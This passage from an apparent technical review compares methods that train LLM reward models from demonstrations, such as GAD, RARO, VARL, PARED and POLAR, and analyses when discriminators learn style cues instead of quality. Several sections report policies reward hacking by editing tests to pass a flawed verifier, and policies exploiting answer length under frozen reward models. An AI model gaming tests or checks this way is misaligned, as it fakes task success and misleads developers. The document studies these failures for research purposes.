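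Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, and a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The weights they tried were also very small. Suppose the initial policy hacks 1% of the time. A policy that always hacks, in the same ways, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6 from it. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while hacking every time raises the reward from about 0.2 to 1. A much heavier penalty might have prevented the hacking, but it would probably have slowed learning. In the story test, raising the weight reduced the improvement in win rate.

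Hacking under VARL increased briefly around step 30 and then fell back. Damani and colleagues plausibly attribute VARL's success to the discriminator learning to recognise hacked answers as the policy's. The density ratio partly supports this explanation. If 96% of the policy's passing answers are hacks, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator gives a hack D = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96) = 0.09 and an honest answer D = 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04) = 0.96, about ten times as much.

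But this advantage disappears as hacking becomes rarer. When 10% of the policy's passing answers are hacks, hacks and honest answers both score 0.5, and below that level hacks score higher. An ideal discriminator would leave the hacking rate at 10% or higher, because 10% of the reference answers are hacks. The measured rate was 1%, lower than the theory predicts. Perhaps the policy edited the tests in different ways from o4-mini, so the discriminator could penalise its hacks however rare they became. Damani and colleagues do not claim that VARL will always prevent hacking, and it would presumably do much worse if most of the demonstrations were hacks.

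Multiplying the two rewards also mattered. When Damani and colleagues added them instead, a hacked answer kept the full point from the flawed verifier even if the discriminator gave it almost nothing, and the policy did much worse. On bug fixing, where the tests were sound, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

### PARED: scoring a few named features

*Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations* (PARED), by Wiliński and colleagues, gives the discriminator only the eight features listed in the previous section, not the text itself. These include ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate model, Gemma 3 27B. The discriminator is a logistic regression on the features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights in all. A developer can read these weights to see what raises the reward, which is hardly possible with the billions of parameters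 in GAD's discriminator.

The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, which came from GPT-5.1 rather than people, despite the paper's title. Half were answers for an adult user and half for a child. Each audience had its own discriminator, but both shared one policy. During training, Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminators on a mix of the original data and the policy's recent answers.

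Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It judged each pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues dropped pairs where the two verdicts disagreed. SFT alone won 79.0% of the remaining comparisons. SFT followed by PARED won 85.8% and SFT followed by DPO won 82.0%, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. PARED alone won only 72.1%, but it was more useful when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, SFT alone won 57.9%, and PARED won about 65% with or without SFT first.

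The ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness are judgements of quality, so some of the improvement might come from them rather than from the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by training a policy to maximise the average of the two ratings, with no discriminator. When training started from the original model, this policy did as well as PARED, with a win rate of 72.4%. When training started from the SFT model, its win rate was 73.8%, compared with 85.8% for PARED. On Qwen2.5, the demonstrations therefore seem to have helped only after SFT.

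The results for a second policy, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, support the opposite conclusion. SFT left it level with the original model at 50.1%, and adding PARED raised this to 61.8%, with the improvement concentrated in answers for children. Ignoring the demonstrations and maximising the two ratings directly did better, at 75.9%, than learning from the demonstrations how to weigh the features. A third experiment used Qwen2.5, a different set of prompts, and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. In that experiment, PARED worked better without SFT (71.7%) than with it (66.6%). It is hard to say in advance which version a developer should use.

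PARED's discriminator was also much better at recognising the reference than at choosing between answers from the same model. In a separate test with answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, its AUC (the chance that a random reference answer scores above a random policy answer) was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But when it picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, the judge preferred its choice to another random candidate only 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much.

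### POLAR: comparing an answer with a reference answer

GAD, RARO, VARL and PARED all train a reward model for one particular policy and reference. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead train one that works with any reference answer a developer supplies. Their method, Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR), has three stages.

In pre-training, the reward model scores a pair of answers to the same prompt. Dou and colleagues collected answers from many different language models. For each prompt they took two answers from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another model, B. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the score of the pair (A₁, A₂) above that of (A₁, B). This source label records only whether two answers came from the same model. Neither model has to be better than the other, so a developer can produce such data in very large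 amounts.

Fine-tuning then teaches the reward model to judge quality. People rank three answers from the same model, and the reward model learns to score the second-best answer above the worst when the best is the reference. In the last stage, the developer freezes the reward model and provides a reference answer, written by a person or a strong model, for each training prompt. The policy's reward is the score its answer receives when paired with that reference.

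Dou and colleagues first tested whether the reward model agreed with existing preference rankings. They gave it the top-ranked answer as the reference and had it choose between the second and third. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose correctly 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Seeing the best answer helps considerably, and the conventional models had not been trained to use one, but the researchers did try adding the reference to those models' prompts and reported whichever result was better.

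As a more direct test, they then trained four policies and measured them on 20 standard benchmarks. Training with POLAR raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 47.4% to 56.3%, while training with the best conventional reward model, ten times POLAR's size, raised it to 49.6%. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, POLAR raised the average from 64.5% to 70.5%, and the conventional model raised it to 67.2%.

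A further experiment on the model InternLM3 separates the sources of the improvement. Training with a conventional reward model, built from the same human rankings, raised its average from 56.5% to 59.7%. Giving the reward model a reference answer raised the average to 60.8%, and adding the pre-training raised it to 63.2%. Almost half of the total improvement therefore came from the human rankings, and most of the rest from pre-training. SFT on the same reference answers left InternLM3 at 56.4%, so the reference answers helped this policy little until a reward model compared the policy's own answers with them.

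The two sizes of POLAR predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one was better for training policies. It raised Llama 3.1's average to 56.3%, while the 1.8-billion-parameter version raised it to only 52.7%. The ability to rank finished answers poorly predicted how useful a reward model would be in training, much as PARED's high AUC was weak evidence of its ability to choose among similar answers.

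POLAR's main practical drawback is that every training prompt needs a reference answer. Dou and colleagues report early signs that an answer to a different prompt with similar reasoning may also work, which would reduce the number of reference answers needed, but they have not yet tested this systematically.

### The five designs side by side

| Method | Reference | Negatives | Reward for the policy | Does the reward model change during RL? |
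|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | GPT-5-Chat | The policy's latest answers | Discriminator's score, relative to the group | Yes, with every batch |
| RARO | GPT-5, known mathematics answers or published poets | The policy's latest and earlier answers | 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, part of a point for a tie, otherwise 0 | Yes, in the same update as the policy |
| VARL | Human programmers and writers, or o4-mini | The policy's latest and earlier answers that passed the verifier | Verifier's verdict × D | Yes, when its accuracy drops below 80% |
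| PARED | GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 | Answers from the initial policy and recent answers from the current one | log D, based on eight features | Yes, through regular refitting |
| POLAR | A person or a strong model, with one answer per prompt | Another model's answers in pre-training, lower-ranked answers in fine-tuning | Score of the policy's answer when paired with the reference answer | No |

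## Does the reward model learn quality, or only who wrote the answer?

GAD, RARO, VARL and PARED all train their reward models on labels that record whether the reference or the policy wrote each answer. If the reference makes fewer mistakes than the policy, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to spot mistakes. If the reference also writes longer answers, uses more headings or repeats a particular phrase, the reward model can lower its loss by detecting those features instead, which is usually much easier. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained on raw text can pick up on verbosity, word choice or formatting, and so push the policy towards superficial imitation.

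### Why an easy cue can outweigh quality

Suppose the reference uses headings in 90% of its answers and gets 80% of them right. The policy uses headings in 10% of its answers and gets 60% right. For both, answers with headings are no more likely to be correct than answers without. An ideal discriminator would then give these scores:

| Answer | Reference | Policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with headings | 72% | 6% | 2.48 |
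| Wrong, with headings | 18% | 4% | 1.50 |
| Correct, without headings | 8% | 54% | −1.91 |
| Wrong, without headings | 2% | 36% | −2.89 |

The reward model scores a wrong answer with headings 3.4 points higher than a correct answer without them, even though the reference is better than the policy and every label correctly identifies which answer came from the reference.

A real discriminator might not learn to check correctness at all. In this example, always predicting 50% gives an average cross-entropy of 0.693. Using only correctness lowers this to 0.669, while using only headings lowers it to 0.325. Using both lowers it only slightly further, to 0.316. Detecting a heading also takes almost no computation, whereas checking an answer may require solving the problem. With limited data and capacity, training could easily produce a discriminator that detects headings and ignores correctness.

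AUC, the usual measure of a discriminator, would not reveal this. A discriminator that checked only for headings would have an AUC of 0.90, and learning to judge correctness as well would raise that only to 0.92. A high AUC shows that the discriminator can tell the two sources apart, but not that the difference it detects matters to readers.

Some cues are so obvious that developers remove them in advance. In VARL's bug-fixing task, the human demonstrations contain only the corrected program, while the policy reasons before writing its own. Damani and colleagues delete this reasoning before the discriminator sees the answer, because the discriminator could otherwise separate the two sources perfectly by checking whether an answer includes reasoning.

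Even then, the discriminator did not learn to recognise a working program, since a policy trained on its score alone fixed no more bugs than before. Damani and colleagues found much the same on Countdown-Code, the number puzzles with editable tests, where the policy trained on the discriminator alone rarely tampered with the tests but hardly got better at solving the puzzles.

### Taking the positives from the policy's own family

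One way to remove cues about who wrote an answer is to avoid using the reference's text as positive examples. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) calls the underlying problem heterogeneity. The demonstrations come from a person or a larger model whose habits, such as favoring certain verbs or a particular layout, differ from the policy's.

To fix this, they first fine-tune the policy on the demonstrations. They then use the fine-tuned policy's answers as positives and the initial policy's answers as negatives. Both sets come from the same underlying model, so they should differ mainly in what the fine-tuning changed.

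Sun and van der Schaar also predicted that the worst combination would be the demonstrations as positives and the *fine-tuned* policy's answers as negatives. SFT closes part of the quality gap, but the two sources still have different habits, so habits make up more of the remaining differences that the reward model can detect.

They tested the idea on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as the reference. The policies were small even for 2024, with GPT-2 used for the harmlessness prompts and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for the helpfulness prompts. Each reward model picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned policy, and public reward models scored the picks. The reward model with fine-tuned positives did better than both versions that used GPT-4's text directly, and it matched or beat one trained on human preference labels.

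GPT-4 also compared some of the picks. On harmlessness, the picks of the reward model with fine-tuned positives beat those of the preference-trained model on 42% of prompts and lost on 23%. On helpfulness, they won on 32% and lost on 38%. They beat the fine-tuned policy's ordinary answers on 68% of the harmlessness prompts and 93% of the helpfulness prompts. These are good results for a method that needs no preference labels.

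The remedy removes only the habits that fine-tuning fails to copy. It would work well in Christiano's video game example, where the classifier learns that whoever collects a star is human. The program cannot collect stars even after fine-tuning, so no stars would appear among the positives. But SFT copies surface habits well. Ye and colleagues measured how many short word sequences a 14-billion-parameter policy shared with GPT-5-Chat. The policy shared more after SFT than after GAD, although GPT-4o gave the SFT version the lower score. If SFT passes on phrases the reference uses often, they will still appear among the positives. Sun and van der Schaar rate the heterogeneity of their method as low rather than zero.

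The ideal reward model would also add no information. Its score would be the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the fine-tuned policy and its probability under the initial policy. A developer who has both models can calculate this without training a reward model. Training one is useful only if the reward model generalises better than the calculated ratio, for example by being less sensitive to incidental wording.

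Another of Sun and van der Schaar's results suggests that heterogeneity is not always harmful. They ran DPO with GPT-4's answers as chosen and the initial policy's answers as rejected, so the pairs contained every difference in habit between the two models. On both tasks, this did better than DPO on human preference data. GPT-4 was so much stronger than the two policies that its answer was probably better nearly every time. The reward models used for scoring may also have rewarded GPT-4's habits.

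### Recognising the reference and ranking the policy's answers

In training, a reward model learns to tell the reference's answers from the policy's. Its task in use is different, because it compares several answers that all come from the policy.

Suppose we use the discriminator that checks only for headings to pick the best of 16 policy answers. It picks an answer with headings if there is one, and that answer is correct 60% of the time, the same as a random pick. So a discriminator can have an AUC of 0.90 and still be no better than chance at choosing good answers. The ideal discriminator from the table would pick a correct answer about 81% of the time, because it uses correctness to break ties. A scorer that considered only correctness would find a correct answer almost every time.

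PARED's best-of-16 test shows a similar pattern, with a high AUC but an overall win rate of only 58.2%. The picks won 62.7% of the time for children and 54.1% for adults. The confidence interval for adults runs from 48.8% to 59.3%, so the adult score may not have helped at all.

The lack of variety that Wiliński and colleagues blame for this result is a little surprising, because they used eight versions of the prompt and a range of sampling temperatures. It may well be the cause, but it is hard to separate from another explanation. The features that distinguish GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B may vary little among 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B to the same prompt, and the discriminator may never have had to weigh accurately the features that do vary. Having the judge choose the best of the 16 would show how much room for improvement there was.

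As a control, Wiliński and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's demonstrations, which it wrote with instructions on how to answer an adult or a child, with its answers under a neutral prompt. The AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 in the original comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B. In the control, the discriminator could use only the effect of the instructions, which is what the demonstrations were supposed to teach. Much of the original AUC therefore came from other differences between the two models. Some of those could be real differences in quality, since GPT-5.1 is presumably the better model.

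The same mismatch affects reward models trained on preferences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning applies a reward model only to the policy's own answers, while benchmarks usually measure its accuracy on answers from other models. To study the effect, they treated an existing reward model's scores as the true preferences and trained five new reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy.

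When none of its training pairs came from the policy, the reward model correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from the benchmark data but only 58.7% of pairs of policy answers. When all of them came from the policy, the figures were 63.0% and 66.0%. The first model scores 13 percentage points higher on the benchmark data, but the second is better at the comparisons that training requires. In these experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

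This experiment does not isolate accuracy, because the reward model trained only on the policy's answers also gave those answers scores with twice the variance of the scores from the model trained on none of them. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model scores the policy's answers close together, even if it ranks them accurately. In their tests, this variance predicted early improvement much better than accuracy alone. A discriminator could rank the policy's answers poorly, because none of its training pairs show which of two policy answers is better. It may also give them all similarly low scores, because they all look like the policy's work.

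RARO is the best evidence that a reward model can still learn from source labels to rank a policy's answers. In Cai and colleagues' DeepMath tournaments, described earlier, having the critic choose among 16 answers also raised accuracy for smaller policies, from 41.6% to 53.6% with 1.5 billion parameters and from 47.5% to 57.9% with 3 billion.

The format of the data probably explains much of this success. RARO's critic sees only final answers, such as the policy's "y = x" on one problem. Two expressions this short offer few clues to who wrote them, so the critic has to identify the correct one. Poems are full of such clues, and using the critic to choose among 16 of them did not improve the policy's win rate. But mathematics also differs from poetry in having right answers, and the critic's preferences may simply have differed from the GPT-5 judge's.

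### How a policy exploits the cues

A reward model that only picks among existing answers can do only limited damage, because the policy that wrote them was not trained to score well on it. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise its score, so a weak preference for long answers in the reward model can produce answers far longer than any in the training data.

Ye and colleagues showed this with a frozen version of GAD's discriminator. They first fine-tuned the policy on GPT-5-Chat's answers, then trained the discriminator on the fine-tuned policy's answers for two passes through the data, froze it, and used its score as the reward. Within about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat averaged 329 on their main test. The normal, online version did not show this runaway growth in length.

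PARED's frozen version failed in the same way, and its discriminator uses few enough features that we can see why. In the run that started from the SFT model, the policy's average answer length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator had learned positive weights for length and length squared. If we ignore how length interacts with the other features, that increase multiplies the discriminator's odds that GPT-5.1 wrote the answer by roughly ten for adults and eight for children.

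By then, the discriminator's AUC was 0.076, meaning that it scored a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random policy answer less than 8% of the time. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress, but the judge preferred this policy to the original model only 58.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the SFT model from which training started. Training on the frozen reward had therefore undone most of the benefit of SFT.

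Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with online updates, from both starting points, and with length removed from the features. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the original model.

| Features | Starting policy | Frozen discriminator | Online discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | SFT model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
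| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | SFT model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With all eight features and the SFT start, online updates kept the average length to 648 tokens, and the online policy beat the frozen one on quality in 84.2% of direct comparisons. Without the length feature, the difference nearly vanished. This suggests that online updating helped in this experiment mainly by correcting that one bad feature. Wiliński and colleagues judged the policies without the length feature in a separate batch, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable, but the comparison within each row is sound.

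The starting model also mattered. The frozen run from the original model did not produce very long answers, and a direct comparison between its policy and the online run's was inconclusive. This fits Sun and van der Schaar's prediction about comparing demonstrations with a fine-tuned policy. At first, the discriminator barely separated the SFT model's answers from GPT-5.1's (AUC 0.52), so the reward contained little useful information. Training then amplified the remaining signal, which was mostly length.

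### Does online updating solve the problem?

The argument for online updating is that easy cues delay learning about quality but do not prevent it, because a cue stops raising the score once the policy has adopted it. In the headings example, the policy would soon use headings in 90% of its answers. Retraining the discriminator would then bring the score for headings to zero, so only correctness would affect the score, with a log ratio of 0.29 for correct answers and −0.69 for wrong ones. If the policy used headings in every answer, the discriminator would start to penalise them.

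That works only if the policy can reproduce the cue. In Christiano's example, the program never manages to collect a star, so stars remain just as useful for recognising the human after the classifier is retrained, and the program keeps trying to collect them. Language models can easily copy headings and length, but a small policy might never match a stronger model's range of vocabulary.

Retraining can also make the policy cycle instead of improving steadily, even when the negatives include old answers. When Damani and colleagues gave VARL's discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. This probably happens because a discriminator that prefers long stories pushes the policy past the length of human stories, and the retrained discriminator then pushes it back too far.

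RARO's critic also trains alongside the policy. When Cai and colleagues trained it without its store of old answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten how to detect. The critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

GAD trained stably without such a store, and it is not clear why. One possible reason is that RARO uses a single model as both policy and critic, so learning to write answers might make it lose some of its ability to judge them. But Cai and colleagues also tried separate models and got slightly worse results, so sharing a model may not be the cause.

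A store does not always stabilize training either. RARO's rewards still oscillated on poetry, and so did its score on held-out prompts, although the score rose overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to image generation, where a powerful discriminator can overfit to temporary quirks of the generator. They also suggest a more benign explanation, that several styles of poem may be equally good and the policy may be moving between them.

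Online updating also does not ensure that the policy matches the reference, even in answer length. On Dolly, one of the prompt sets Ye and colleagues used to test generalisation, GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 149 tokens. The largest policy's answers averaged 151 after SFT but 263 after GAD, compared with 202 before any training. Ye and colleagues say that GAD preserves the original model's typical answer length while adding the reference's general style. That fits some of the test sets, but on Dolly the answers after GAD were about 30% longer than the original model's.

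PARED's online run from the SFT model is similarly puzzling. Its win rate rose while the policy became less like the demonstrations on the features that the reward model used. The measured distance between them roughly tripled, with length a large part of the change. The policy may have improved in ways that these measurements miss. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also favor longer answers or a particular style.

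Frozen reward models do not always fail. PARED's frozen reward model worked about as well as the online version once it could no longer use length. POLAR's is frozen throughout reinforcement learning and improved all four policies tested with it. Whether a reward model is frozen or online seems to matter less than whether it depends on something the policy can easily exaggerate. If it does, online updating is a valuable safeguard, but it is better to keep the reward model from learning the shortcut.

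### Changing what the reward model can learn from

The most direct way to do this is to hide the cue. For VARL's main story experiment, Damani and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, summarize each story's plot, style, tone and similar qualities. The discriminator saw only these summaries. Training was more stable than with the full text, and the stories did better with the model that judged them during training. This kind of transformation, called a *feature map*, lets developers choose which aspects of the demonstrations the policy should imitate. If a language model does the transformation, they can make that choice by writing a prompt.

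Anything a feature map leaves out earns no reward, so a map that only summarises the plot cannot teach the policy to write better sentences. Developers can also include a shortcut by mistake. Wiliński and colleagues chose PARED's features by hand, and length was one of them. They could at least find the problem by reading the weights, whereas with a large discriminator the first sign of a shortcut may be the policy's strange behaviour.

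VARL's verifier also helps by checking correctness, so the discriminator can specialise in style. This doesn't help with essays or advice, which have no verifier, so the reward model has to score substance too.

Another option is to train on counterfactual pairs, which differ in quality but not in style. A developer could insert a factual error into a reference answer, or remove a necessary step, and use the damaged copy as the negative. Both versions would have the same headings and phrases and about the same length, so a discriminator that checks only for headings, as in the earlier example, would do no better than guessing, and only judging correctness could lower the loss. The developer could also rewrite a policy answer in the reference's style without changing its content, and train the reward model to give both versions the same score.

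Counterfactual pairs also allow a shortcut, because editing may leave traces. If a language model inserts the errors, the reward model might learn to recognise clumsy edits, or only the kinds of error that the language model tends to insert, which could be quite different from the policy's real mistakes. Wiliński and colleagues' control, which used GPT-5.1 for both answers, suggests a simpler variant in which the same strong model writes both answers under different instructions. This needs no editing, but the reward model then learns only what the instructions changed.

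All these remedies reduce the influence of authorship without identifying which answer is better. POLAR's human rankings do identify the better answer, and they train the reward model on the kind of comparison it will make during reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the ranked answers should come from the policy itself where possible. This requires some of the labelling that source labels were meant to avoid, but developers could use source labels for most of the training and collect rankings for only a small share of the prompts.

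## How much better than the policy should the reference be?

Experiments so far suggest that the reference should be clearly better than the policy, but that improving it further adds little. Source labels are right more often when the reference is much stronger, but such a reference is also easier to recognise, and the policy may be unable to do some of what it does. There is less evidence that a reference can be too strong, and some of it is contradictory.

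### Quality and gap

The quality of the positive is different from its margin over the negative. Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5, and the answers in one pair score 4.6 and 4.4, while those in another score 3.2 and 2.2. SFT uses only the positive, so it should learn more from the answer rated 4.6. A method that learns from the contrast might learn more from the second pair, where the gap is five times as large.

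When the policy writes the negatives, a developer can't vary the reference's quality separately from its gap over the policy. Switching to a reference rated half a point higher raises both by half a point. Separating them requires taking the negatives from another model.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. The paper tests this by training policies with DPO, without a reward model, on pairs of answers that, in most of the experiments, were both written by other models. It also supports the hypothesis with a theorem about simple classifiers and a toy experiment on bold headings.

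One experiment used a public preference dataset without the answers from models rated about as high as Llama 3.2 3B or higher. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5. SFT on the preferred answers alone instead lowered the average to 56.1, because the policy learned to imitate weaker models.

A second test used that policy's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the positives and answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the negatives. DPO raised the policy's average from 63.9 to 64.3, and swapping the labels lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point improvement is small by itself, but the drop after the swap shows that it mattered which model's answers were the positives.

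### Replacing strong positives with weak ones

The larger experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. Its developers' preference data included answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o chose the best answer to each prompt as the positive. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the positives from one small model and the negatives from the next smaller model in the same family, without checking that each positive was better.

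| Positives | Negatives | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o's choice from strong models | A lower-rated answer | 63.0 |

On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the original positives 4.44 on average and those from Qwen2.5 3B 3.98. Qwen2.5 3B scored 57.5 on the benchmarks, about the same as the policy before training. Yet its answers worked as well as the original positives when paired with answers from a weaker model.

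The three small-model datasets use source labels, which record only which model wrote each answer. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that preferred Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B. When Geng and colleagues replaced these labels with GPT-4o's verdicts, the policy averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 it averaged with source labels. So with a gap of this size between the models, source labels that were wrong about one time in five worked as well as a judge's verdicts, at least for DPO.

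The same pair of small models raised a second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when OLMo was trained on its original preference data. The Tülu policy reached 62.4 with SimPO, a relative of DPO, one point below its score with DPO.

### Twenty-one pairs of models

To measure the effect of the gap, Geng and colleagues used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. These form 21 pairs, and the larger model in each pair supplied the positives. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap for a pair was the difference between the two models' average ratings. The researchers then trained the Tülu policy on each of the 21 datasets.

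The policy's benchmark average rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, though its developers built it very differently. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen2.5 1.5B's outputs over Qwen2.5 0.5B's improved the policy less than expected for their gap. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the 1.5B model was the only source of positives much weaker than the policy. It scored 45.8 on the benchmarks, while the policy scored 57.2.

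They also grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the positives and took the best result from each group. Once the positives came from a model about as good as the policy, using a stronger model made little further difference, even though the comparison slightly favoured the strong models because the 72B group had six datasets to choose from and the 3B group had two. SFT, by contrast, improved the policy only when the answers came from a model stronger than the policy, and the improvement grew with that model's strength. DPO with positives from the 3B model still beat SFT on answers from the 72B model, but the policy had already been through SFT on strong answers, so further SFT may have had less to add.

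### Why did the strongest positives sometimes hurt?

Training on two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the positives came from the 72B model, and the negatives came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, the policy's probabilities for both the positives and the negatives fell.

DPO allows this because its loss depends on how much the positive's log probability has risen relative to the negative's. If training lowers the log probability of the positive by 2 and that of the negative by 5, the loss falls, even though the policy is now less likely to write either answer. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then makes good behaviour rarer.

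The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Answers from the 32B and 14B models are also much better than the policy's, yet preferring 32B answers over 14B answers didn't leave the policy worse than when it started. Geng and colleagues say they don't know which properties of a gap matter besides its size.

This failure should matter less when the policy writes the negatives, because the failure requires negatives far better than the policy's usual answers. Pairing a strong reference with the policy is more like pairing the 72B model with a small one, which didn't cause this problem.

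The levelling-off at 0.55 is harder to apply to reward models. DPO only needs the gap to provide a direction in which to move the policy, while a reward model has to learn what separates the two sources and apply it to new answers. A wider gap in quality often comes with wider differences in style, which could mislead the reward model. The gap also stayed fixed in these experiments, but with an online reward model it shrinks as the policy improves. A reference that starts 0.6 points ahead would soon be less than 0.55 ahead, so a developer would probably want a larger margin at the start.

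### The gap between models and the gap within a pair

A reference that is half a point better on average may be two points better on some prompts and no better on others, but every pair carries the same source label. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *generator-level* gap, the difference in capability between the models that write the two answers, from the *sample-level* gap, the difference in quality between the two answers in a given pair.

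They studied mathematical reasoning, training the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron as the policy, mainly with DPO. The negatives came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, and the positives from six models of increasing strength. GPT-OSS-120B rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and whether each step followed from the one before.

Stronger positives hardly changed the policy's mathematics scores, but scores on science and coding benchmarks, which the training data did not cover, rose with the strength of the model that wrote the positives. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy was already too good at mathematics to improve much. This partly qualifies Geng and colleagues' result, since stronger positives can still help on tasks outside the training data after they stop helping on tasks in it.

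Lee and colleagues attribute the wider improvement to larger sample-level gaps. For step-by-step coherence, the average gap grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B as the source of positives to 1.6 with s1-14B and 2.0 with s1-32B. But the gap was already 2.01 with Nemotron-8B, which was one of the six sources and the same model as the policy, and it rose only to 2.08 with a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron. If science and coding scores kept improving between those two Nemotron models, the rated gaps can explain little of that improvement. The judge may have missed what the larger model did better, or its scale may have been too coarse at the top.

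They also tested whether the gap was mainly about getting the right final answer. All the answers came from the same 4-billion-parameter Nemotron, so the positives did not come from a stronger model than the negatives. On 3,500 problems, they built all four combinations of correct and incorrect positives and negatives. The policy scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. A correct positive with an incorrect negative did best, but even preferring an *incorrect* answer to a correct one gave a small improvement.

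Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the policy learns must come from the quality of the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. Another possibility is that DPO on almost any pairs of long solutions helps this policy a little. This can't be true of every policy, because swapping the labels made Llama worse in Geng and colleagues' experiment. A control with randomly assigned labels would have helped to show whether it is true of this one. On science questions, the two versions with incorrect negatives scored 57.3% and 57.1%, and those with correct negatives scored 56.7% and 56.6%. If this small difference is real, the correctness of the negative mattered slightly more than that of the positive.

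The sample-level gap was most useful for choosing data. Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers from s1-32B and s1-3B and kept only those with the largest gaps in the judge's ratings. Training on just the top 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder problems. With the right selection, 5,000 pairs matched or beat the full 16,500. Step-by-step coherence was the most reliable quality to select on.

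A developer who trains a discriminator could likewise use a judge to compare a batch of reference and policy answers, then drop the pairs where the reference is barely better. The judge would run only once for each pair instead of on every answer during reinforcement learning, but the selection would go out of date as the policy improved.

### Positives and negatives that differ by a single mistake

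A sample-level gap can also exist when both answers come from the reference. The previous section suggested damaging a reference answer and using the damaged copy as the negative. Fanconi and colleagues tested a version of this. For school mathematics problems, they changed numbers in the expert's solution, swapped the final answer with an earlier number, or flipped arithmetic signs. For medical questions, they had a ChatGPT model write plausible reasoning that led to a wrong option. They used the damaged versions as negatives alongside the policy's incorrect answers.

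The experiment measured the effect on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The baseline was a reward model that already treated the policy's correct answers as positives, and each version below included a further kind of damage.

| Negatives | Policy accuracy | Gain from picking the best of 16 | Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's wrong answers only | 56% | +8 points | 77% |
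| With changed numbers | 58% | +10 points | 78% |
| With swapped numbers | 56% | +15 points | 84% |
| With flipped signs | 56% | +18 points | 85% |

The damaged answers made the reward model better at recognising correct answers, but the policies trained on it hardly improved. Its scores' correlation with correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.54, and their correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with all the damage included. This supports the idea that pairs with almost identical style teach a reward model to rely less on style. The experiment doesn't explain why the policies hardly improved. Razin and colleagues' work, described earlier, suggests one possible reason. A more accurate reward model may still score the policy's answers too close together to train the policy quickly.

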